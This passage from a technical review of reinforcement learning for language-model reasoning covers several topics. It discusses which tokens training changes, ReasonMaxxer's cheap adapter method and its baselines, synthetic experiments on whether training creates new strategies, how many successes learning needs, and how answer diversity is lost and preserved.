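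At 1.0% to 4.0% of positions, the trained model preferred a different token that was among the base model's top five, usually its second choice. Entropy at these positions was about 8 to 13 times as high as at the unchanged ones. The table from Akgül and colleagues shows that the trained model preferred a token from outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although their text says it never did. The highest figure was for the 7B model from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trains base models with PPO. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 0.12% is about one token, and we can't tell from the count whether that token mattered.

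They then had the base model write answers again, replacing its token wherever the trained model's first choice differed. This "oracle" reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Under greedy decoding it had to, because every token was then the trained model's first choice, and the result was the trained model's own answer, word for word. Akgül and colleagues treat the match as proof that the few replaced tokens cause the whole gain, but the accuracy would match even if the models disagreed at half the positions. The swapping tests in *Sparse but Critical* didn't have this problem, because they left small differences in place and sampled the tokens.

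The evidence has to come from the two controls. One put a random token from the base model's top 20 in the same positions, and accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. This shows that the choice of token matters, but the test is easy to pass because many of the top 20 tokens would derail a sentence.

The other, more informative control used the trained model's first choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, and left every other token to the base model. This affected 1.2–8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model for the 7B GRPO pair and came close for the 7B PPO pair. The other two pairs improved substantially but fell short of their trained models. For the 7B models, then, most of the useful disagreements between the base and trained models were at positions where the base model was uncertain. Those positions can be found without the trained model,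 but it is still needed to supply the right tokens.

### A small adapter that reproduces the trained model

Akgül and colleagues next tested how much the network must change to produce the gain. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. They trained the adapter to imitate the trained model's next-token distributions on its answers to 100 problems. With 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base model, the adapter matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter with 688,000 parameters, 0.04% as many as the base model, scored 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.2% for the trained model and 23.3% for the base model.

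This shows that a small update can hold the improvement once someone has found it. Akgül and colleagues also claim that the adapter captures the trained model's entire change in behavior, but they compared only accuracy, and two models can be equally accurate while giving different answers. The adapter was also fitted to the finished model, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the improvement was to find.

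### One pass over the base model's own answers

To find the improvement without a trained model, Akgül and colleagues built a method called ReasonMaxxer:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems. The method keeps 50 problems that have both correct and wrong answers, which leaves 1,000 answers.
2. It marks the tokens where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, chosen by trying several values on held-out problems.
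3. It gives each answer an advantage $A$ by the same formula as GRPO.
4. It trains an adapter on the 1,000 answers once, which takes about 125 updates.

If $D$ is the set of marked tokens and $N$ the set of all other tokens, the adapter minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t\in D} A \log p_\theta(x_t) \;+\; \frac{0.2}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N} \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The first term makes the marked tokens more likely if they come from a correct answer and less likely if they come from a wrong one. The second keeps the model close to its starting point everywhere else.

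Akgül and colleagues describe the method as free of reinforcement learning, but it still uses a reward for correctness and GRPO's advantage, and at the first update the first term pushes the marked tokens in the same direction as GRPO would. It leaves out the loop in which the changing model keeps writing new answers. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only on correct answers raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, and including the wrong ones raised it to 50.2%. The paper varies the entropy threshold but doesn't report a run on all tokens, so it is unclear how much the restriction to uncertain positions contributes.

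The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with training costs in brackets. SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero are published models that started from the same base models. Their costs are partly estimated from training scripts, whereas Akgül and colleagues measured their own.

| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
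| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | 46.1% ($600) | – | 46.3% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

At 7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat ReasonMaxxer on five of the six benchmarks, including MATH-500 (73.2% against 70.6%) and OlympiadBench (45.4% against 41.1%). At 32B, it was ahead on three, including GSM8K, where it led by 8 points. ReasonMaxxer's slightly higher average at that size depends on its lead on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

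### How strong the baselines are

The AIME scores that Akgül and colleagues give for the published models look too low. They give 6.7% for SimpleRL's 32B model on AIME 2024, whereas *Sparse but Critical* reports 25.5% for the SimpleRL version of the same base model. Their score for the untrained base model is also lower, at 1.7% against 8.2%. Prompts, length limits and answer extraction can all affect such scores.

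ReasonMaxxer scored 11.7% on this test, well above SimpleRL's 6.7% but less than half of the 25.5% SimpleRL scored under the other settings. Using 25.5% in the six-benchmark average raises SimpleRL from 40.9% to 44.1% and eliminates ReasonMaxxer's 3-point lead. That comparison isn't fair either, because ReasonMaxxer might also score higher under those settings. SimpleRL's two scores differ so much that the published comparison can't establish whether the two methods perform equally well at 32B.

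The results for General-Reasoner, a trained version of Qwen3-4B, suggest the same problem. It scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on AMC 2023 and 2.1% on AIME 2024, both below its base model. A model that good on MATH-500 should not do so badly on AMC, so the evaluation probably failed for it on those two tests. ReasonMaxxer's average across all six benchmarks is higher than General-Reasoner's, 47.6% to 40.6%, but without those two tests it is lower, 57.2% to 59.2%.

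One possible cause is the prompt. Akgül and colleagues gave every model in a family the same one, but ReasonMaxxer had trained on answers to that prompt, while the published models may have trained with different ones. If so, some of ReasonMaxxer's advantage could come from familiarity with the test format. ReasonMaxxer probably still provides a useful improvement for a few dollars, because its gains over the base models are large, particularly at 7B, where the MATH-500 score rose from 58.6% to 70.6%.

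The comparison also leaves out DAPO, the strongest trained version of Qwen2.5-32B discussed so far, which scored 44.8% on AIME 2024 in *Sparse but Critical*. Different settings could explain part of the gap between that score and ReasonMaxxer's 11.7%, but some of it may be because ReasonMaxxer trains only on answers the base model wrote at the start. In the GRPO run by Zhang and colleagues, the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens as the model trained on its own newer answers. ReasonMaxxer can't build on longer answers in this way.

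## 2026: when training produces strategies the base model lacked

Substitutes that take less compute than reinforcement learning did best on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. To test whether reinforcement learning can produce strategies the base model lacked, researchers need to know what that model could do before training. From late 2025, several groups addressed this by pretraining small models on text the researchers had generated, or by inventing tasks that an existing model was unlikely to have seen.

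They also need to be clear about what counts as new. A token is new if the base model would almost never have chosen it at that position. A combination of steps is new if the base model could carry out each step but didn't put them together. A solved problem is new if the base model failed it in every attempt, which depends on how many attempts it had. A result can be new in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model might solve a new problem without choosing any new tokens, by making twenty ordinary choices correctly in a row.

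### Problems slightly longer than before

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. A program checked every step of a solution as well as the result, so lucky guesses didn't count.

They then ran GRPO on problems from different difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every run raised pass@1 and none raised pass@128. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which this training didn't include. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

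The base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum on short problems, so the lack of improvement there isn't surprising. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that this reconciles Yue and colleagues with the more optimistic studies, which looked at less familiar tasks. It may explain why some pass@k curves stay flat, but not why others fall, which the overtraining analysis explains better. The longer problems do count as newly solved, though the combinations are new mainly because they are longer, since the operations are the same.

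In a second experiment, pretraining included long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model didn't learn to solve long problems in it. At 1%, the model could solve problems there with up to 20 operations, and its solutions to the harder ones often had a different structure from those in the first setting. A small share of two-operation problems was therefore enough, although 1% of such a large corpus is still a lot of examples.

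### Shortcuts made from single steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for new combinations more directly. They invented a grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more fixed strings. If *b* can expand into *dff*, *dff* can also contract back into *b*. They pretrained a model from scratch on random chains of these single replacements. In reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to one target letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

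The model had 256 tokens for each answer, too few to write out every contraction on the harder problems. It could save space by merging steps. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, then *bae* can contract directly to *a*. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro. The model could also make two unrelated contractions in one step. Neither kind of shortcut appeared in pretraining. Other shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar, but the reward didn't check for that.

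At the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single contractions. Macros became common later and overtook single contractions after about 12,500 iterations. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

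Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the correct rollouts and discards the rest, improved faster at first but then leveled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with wrong rollouts. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, and some pattern appears in $k^+$ of the correct ones and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. GRPO makes the pattern more or less likely according to the sign of

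$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In a group with two correct and two wrong rollouts, an invalid step might appear in one correct rollout and both wrong ones. The fraction of correct rollouts containing the step minus the fraction of wrong ones is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the step because it trains only on the correct rollouts.

Whether macros developed also depended on pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made contractions more common in the pretraining chains, macros appeared earlier and more often during reinforcement learning. This change also made contractions more likely to follow one another, so they pretrained another model with about the same share of contractions but fewer in a row. It developed few macros, much like a model whose pretraining didn't favor contractions at all. The model therefore seems to have needed pretraining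 on sequences of contractions, not just on many individual ones, before it could learn to compress those sequences.

This is good evidence that training produced new combinations and let the model solve new problems within the token limit. But the hardest problems needed only a few more contractions than would fit, so the base model might have solved some of them with more tokens. Training clearly added a way to do the same work in fewer steps.

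Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. At four levels where removing gates one at a time would exceed the token limit, the SFT model rarely solved a circuit even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at these levels within 16 attempts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

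They also checked whether the model could apply its macros to other circuits. In the table, X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

| Simplification | Needed during RL? | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

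The third rule resembles the first two, because in each case the part in brackets is always true or always false. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it. So the model had learned more than fixed strings, but it generalized only to a similar rule. Qwen3-4B had almost certainly seen ordinary Boolean algebra in pretraining, so it is less certain here than in the grammar experiment that the macros were new to the model.

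### Choosing the right strategy for each problem

A model can also improve a great deal without acquiring a new strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems modulo 11, with scrambled symbols in place of the numbers. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forwards is easier on evaluation problems and working backwards is easier on inversion problems, but either strategy can solve both kinds.

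The SFT examples had 2 to 5 steps and showed forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two. GRPO then used problems with either 2 to 5 steps or 6 to 9. The table gives pass@1 on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

| Strategies in SFT | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
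| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that had both strategies learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. The models that had only one strategy barely improved on the kind of problem that strategy didn't suit.

When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of answers with forward reasoning rose to match. The model had learned which problems suited forward reasoning, but the total share alone would suggest that training had amplified it. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, one format usually became dominant. The questions were all school word problems, so keeping several formats was less useful.

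Training also improved the model's strategies, but only when it used harder problems. The backward-only model's score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after training on problems with 6 to 9 steps, but fell to 25.6% after training on problems with 2 to 5. As in the word-problem experiment, the model learned to apply a known method to harder problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any of their runs.

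### How chess moves gain and lose probability

In chess, researchers can follow the probability of every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then GRPO to reward them for solving puzzles. At each position, they averaged a 50-million-parameter model's move probabilities over 128 samples of its written reasoning.

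On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the SFT model's top three already, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, two other changes became more common. In some positions, a correct move rose from below 5% probability into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the most likely wrong move became even more likely. In one hard puzzle, the correct move rose from near the bottom to first place, but a competing wrong move kept a large share of the probability.

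Shen and colleagues tested whether sharpening alone could explain these changes by raising all the SFT model's move probabilities to the same power. The best-fitting power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models by the end of training. Some moves therefore gained or lost far more probability than expected from their original ranking.

The rise of unlikely moves is the closest result here to a new token, since the models write each move as four tokens. But a 5% chance isn't very rare, and a model that gives a winning move a 4% chance will almost certainly find it within 256 attempts. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance per attempt is about 1 in 15,600, and pass@256 is only 1.6%. Training could turn a puzzle like that from unsolved to solved. Even so, pass@16 hardly rose for the larger models, which Shen and colleagues attribute partly to training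 also strengthening wrong moves.

How well a model did after reinforcement learning also depended closely on its pretraining. Models that were better at predicting moves in human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

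### Separate skills may not be enough

Pretraining loss indicates only generally what a model can learn. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tried to predict whether reinforcement learning would work on a particular task. The two measurements were how often the model produced a complete solution before training and how well it could perform each step separately.

The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu used SFT to teach three small models each operation separately, then trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined them. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO.

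| Model | No combined examples | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

All the models in the table could perform each operation almost perfectly. Without combined examples, none of them solved any of the 150 problems in 64 attempts each, and GRPO helped only Gemma. Qu then found that Gemma had already solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. Gemma's gain therefore counts as new by the pass@64 test on the 150 problems, but the model had already combined the operations on a few training problems.

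Other copies learned only the first operation on its own and saw the second only in 300 examples that combined the two. They still failed at the second operation alone, yet GRPO raised their success on combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. So testing the skills separately did not reveal everything these models could do. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring separate skills works better than counting complete solutions.

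Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar result with chains of arithmetic problems. When SFT included two-part chains, GRPO extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When SFT didn't include two-part chains, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

In the letter grammar, the model learned macros that were absent from its pretraining data. It could earn rewards from the start and find shortcuts along the way, because 60% of the training problems fit within the token limit without macros. On the chained problems, it may have had no early rewards to learn from, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

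### How many successes training needs

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the pass@k formula gives a 57% chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success. That chance falls to 7.7% at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.8% at 0.1%. A run with thousands of groups may still contain many successes, so the question is how many are needed for the model to learn.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, investigated this with small models that played a text game. In one puzzle, a locked chest stands beside a key and a hammer. In most games the key works 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so the player should switch to the hammer. The models learned from 9 million generated games, in which the frequency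 of this switch ranged from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

Many groups contain successes with the key, and these don't teach the model to use the hammer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore counted only groups in which at least one rollout switched at the right moment and won. If $q_i$ is the chance of this in one attempt at problem $i$, and each group has $N$ rollouts, the expected number of successful groups in a run is

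$$D = \sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big]$$

They could calculate $D$ from the base model before training. Across 400 runs, the model had about a one in ten chance of learning to switch with 10 expected successful groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80. The table applies their fitted curve to 12,800 groups of eight attempts, the number in their standard run, and assumes the same success rate on every problem.

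| Success rate with the new action | Chance per group of 8 | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 989 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 102 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 1 | 0.3% |

The game had nine pairs of obstacles and tools, like the chest and key, and runs usually learned the switch for all of them or none. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. But at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly the number expected from the count. A run can therefore fail simply because it is too short.

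The count also shows why very large groups can be wasteful. At a success rate of 1%, 1,024 attempts produce about ten successful groups when split into groups of 4 rollouts, but fewer than four when split into groups of 256. In experiments with the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

The threshold of 35 successful groups applies to this game and training recipe. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many. Ordinary GRPO divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, and doing so here required about one and a half times as many. The largest model had only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, but it made too many invalid moves for them to test the threshold.

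The paper describes the threshold as the point where training moves from sharpening to discovery. However, the base models had seen the switch in pretraining and already made it occasionally, so even the successful runs count as sharpening in the broad sense. The threshold separates runs that make a rare action common from runs that make it rarer. One run came closer to discovery. During training, the model never made the switch for one of the nine pairs, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, apparently because it had learned a general habit from the other pairs.

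### Starting with easier problems

If the model never succeeds, more training may achieve nothing. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the base model. The remedy was an easier task and a curriculum, a sequence of training problems that starts within the model's reach and gets harder.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a path-finding task. Ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a center, and the model must find the one that ends at a given node. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this, and training it with a variant of GRPO made no progress. Three methods designed for scarce rewards also failed. Two of them were supposed to reward useful intermediate steps, but they judged a step by whether attempts continuing from it succeeded, and none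 did. Stronger models could supply some successes for one of these methods, but training still failed.

Mixing in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five paths of five nodes, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The model then reached about 85% on the large graphs. A model trained only on the small graphs reached about 65% on the large ones, so most of the skill carried over. Training enabled the model to solve a new problem by teaching it a search method on graphs where it could already earn some rewards.

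The easier problems helped only if they required the same method as the hard ones, though. When the extra graphs had only two paths, the model learned to check two and stop. When the paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly, without backtracking. In both cases it solved the easy graphs but still failed on the hard ones.

In mathematics, it is harder to generate simpler versions of a problem that use the same method. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and repeating the selection as it improves. Cai and colleagues used a similar curriculum, with a few solutions from a teacher. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and after the curriculum the models solved 226 of these. Cai and colleagues also report 350 unsolved cases after training, which means the models had lost 38 that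 they could solve before. The ratio of gains to losses is much better than in ordinary RLVR, but some of the 226 gains could be due to chance, and others to the teacher's solutions.

### Results that nobody had before

The largest AI systems now solve problems whose answers can't have been in their training text. For example, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent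 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

No one had previously proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof must be a new combination of steps. The proof doesn't show whether any individual token would have been unlikely under the base model, or how much reinforcement learning contributed. Pretraining, the computation spent on the search and Alpöge's guidance could all have mattered. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, guidance and number of attempts.

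## 2026: where variety in answers is lost and how it can be kept

A training run can help a model solve new problems while making it abandon some of its ways of solving old ones. Pass@k misses much of this loss. If a model once solved a problem by either algebra or geometry and now uses only algebra, its pass@k may not fall. In 2026, several groups measured the variety of answers directly, traced the losses through the stages of post-training, and tested ways to prevent them.

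### Variety of wording, meaning and method

Like Kirk and colleagues, later researchers measure variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences, but they correct for length. To measure variety of meaning, they use a second network to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the distance between all pairs of embeddings. The Vendi score summarizes the same comparisons as an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16 for 16 samples.

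Post-training can make a model's answers more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On story prompts, post-training raised one version's score for variety in wording from 0.23 to 0.80, but lowered the average embedding distance between its stories, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, from 0.54 to 0.20.

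Neither measure reliably identifies the method of solution. Two different proofs may have similar embeddings because they cover the same subject, and a set of answers can look varied only because many of them are wrong. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, therefore built ModeBench, a set of tasks in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its mode. In graph coloring, for example, each valid coloring is a mode. In algebra, the modes are different routes to the same result. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that belong to mode $c$, their measure is

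$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

which is the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes. (PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity.)

Counting the distinct correct answers would mix variety with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four methods. Another is always right but uses one method 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other three. In eight attempts, the first finds 0.7 methods on average and the second finds 1.7, even though the second relies much more on a single method. Their PCMD values are 0.75 and 0.19, respectively.

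### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published the model after each stage of post-training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much variety each stage removed. SFT comes first, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage is RLVR with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. These stages trained the Think models to reason at length before answering and the Instruct models to answer directly. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO.

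The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, as a share averaged over 15 tasks including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed the written reasoning before comparing the answers.

| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
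| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model whose variety had already fallen to 38%, so it restored some variety. The largest drop during Instruct's own training came at DPO. RL-Zero kept a median of 94% of its variety and never less than 71%.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost so much variety at SFT because only two teacher models generated its examples, whereas Instruct's came from more sources. This is plausible, but no experiment changed only the number of teachers. They ruled out the reasoning format as the cause, since turning off Think's written reasoning lowered accuracy without restoring variety.

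These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole difference in variety between a finished chat model and its base model. But the average doesn't show the large loss on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct lineage, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. GSM8K problems have a single checkable answer, like most problems in RLVR studies.

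RL-Zero's high figure may also partly reflect how little its training changed the model. Its variants scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning was the only stage between the base and trained models, and it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256. So SFT and DPO can account for most of the narrowing in a full pipeline, but reinforcement learning can still narrow answers substantially on the problems it trains on.

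### How one of two correct methods takes over

Sampling changes the ratio between two correct methods because the more common method appears in more rollouts and gets more reinforcement. Neither a reward for correctness nor the KL optimum changes this ratio.

Suppose a model uses a common method in 30% of its answers and a rare one in 20%, and gets the other 50% wrong. In a group of eight, the methods appear 2.4 and 1.6 times on average. Half the answers are correct, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. In an idealized model like that of Sinha and colleagues, each kind of answer has a logit that changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If the constant of proportionality is 1, which is far larger than in real training, the first update adds 0.3 to the common method's logit and 0.2 to the rare one's, and subtracts 0.5 from that of the wrong answers. Repeating the calculation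 gives:

| Updates | Common method | Rare method | Wrong | Ratio of common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 42.5% | 25.6% | 31.8% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 52.9% | 28.5% | 18.6% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 28.8% | 11.1% | 2.09 |
| 4 | 65.1% | 27.8% | 7.1% | 2.34 |

At first both methods gain probability because the wrong answers are losing it. Once few wrong answers remain, the common method keeps gaining and the rare one declines. These changes are averages, and chance makes actual runs less even. At the start, about 17% of groups of eight answers would contain no example of the rare method.

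Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this process with 300 possible answers. Two methods covered 20 correct answers each, and each method started with a probability of about 48%. Their probabilities then diverged, generally more with smaller groups.

In a larger set of 900 runs, some of which started with unequal methods, Li, Galhotra and Cardie tracked when a method's expected number of appearances fell below one per group. This happened within 1,000 updates in 92.4% of runs. The method recovered to one appearance per group within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. For a group of eight, the threshold is a probability of 12.5%, so a method can already be disappearing while it is still fairly common. All these runs had a KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 or 0.05.

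### Measuring the loss of solution methods

d'Aliberti and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the five kinds of ModeBench task with GRPO and two related algorithms. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, PCMD fell. The largest loss was on the Python tasks, where the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training. After one of the algorithms, a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

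Answers from large commercial models were also highly concentrated. On 128 graph-coloring problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for eight answers each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones. The developers don't publish the base versions of most of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this concentration comes from reinforcement learning.

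In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of answers that training raises or lowers together. To check whether these groups match what a person would call a method, they had a language model label correct MATH-500 solutions by method. Pairs of solutions with the same label reinforced each other much more strongly than pairs with different labels.

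Computing these interactions throughout training is expensive, so Huang and colleagues use a cheaper warning signal:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\big\|\sum_i v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability with respect to the logits, and MEI stands for Mirrored Entanglement Index. The index is about 1 when the gradients point in unrelated directions and 16 when all 16 rollouts in a group have the same gradient. In the GRPO runs that lost accuracy, the index crossed the warning level of 1.013 before the drop. On GPQA's science questions, concentration did not lead to the same collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPQA's four-choice format, which doesn't meet the conditions of their theory.

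### Changing how much each correct answer counts

Bayesian Boundary Gating limits the damage by skipping problems the model already solves. Other remedies change how much each correct answer contributes to the update. Lochab and colleagues give more weight to the less probable correct rollouts in a group. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), assigns rollout $i$ a share

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

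of the total advantage of the $n$ correct rollouts, where $\hat q_i$ is the rollout's probability relative to the other correct ones and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. If one of two correct rollouts is four times as probable as the other and $\tau$ is 0.5, they get 35% and 65% of the advantage instead of half each.

Across three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 fell by 2 points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. The share of distinct equations among correct solutions rose from 18.2% to 21.5%, so the gain in pass@64 came with somewhat more varied working. But UCPO can only reweight methods that appear among the rollouts.

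Inverse-probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts give correct answer A, two give correct answer B and six are wrong. Each A rollout earns 1/0.5 = 2 and each B rollout earns 1/0.125 = 8, so each answer earns 16 in total. The group average is 2, so A has an advantage of zero and B is strongly reinforced. The method also caps the reward for very rare outcomes to keep training stable.

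Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of valid answers that the trained model could find from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. The method needs a way to tell which answers count as the same outcome. On a mathematics problem with a single correct answer, every correct rollout has the same outcome, even when the reasoning differs. The scaling then multiplies all the positive rewards by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation.

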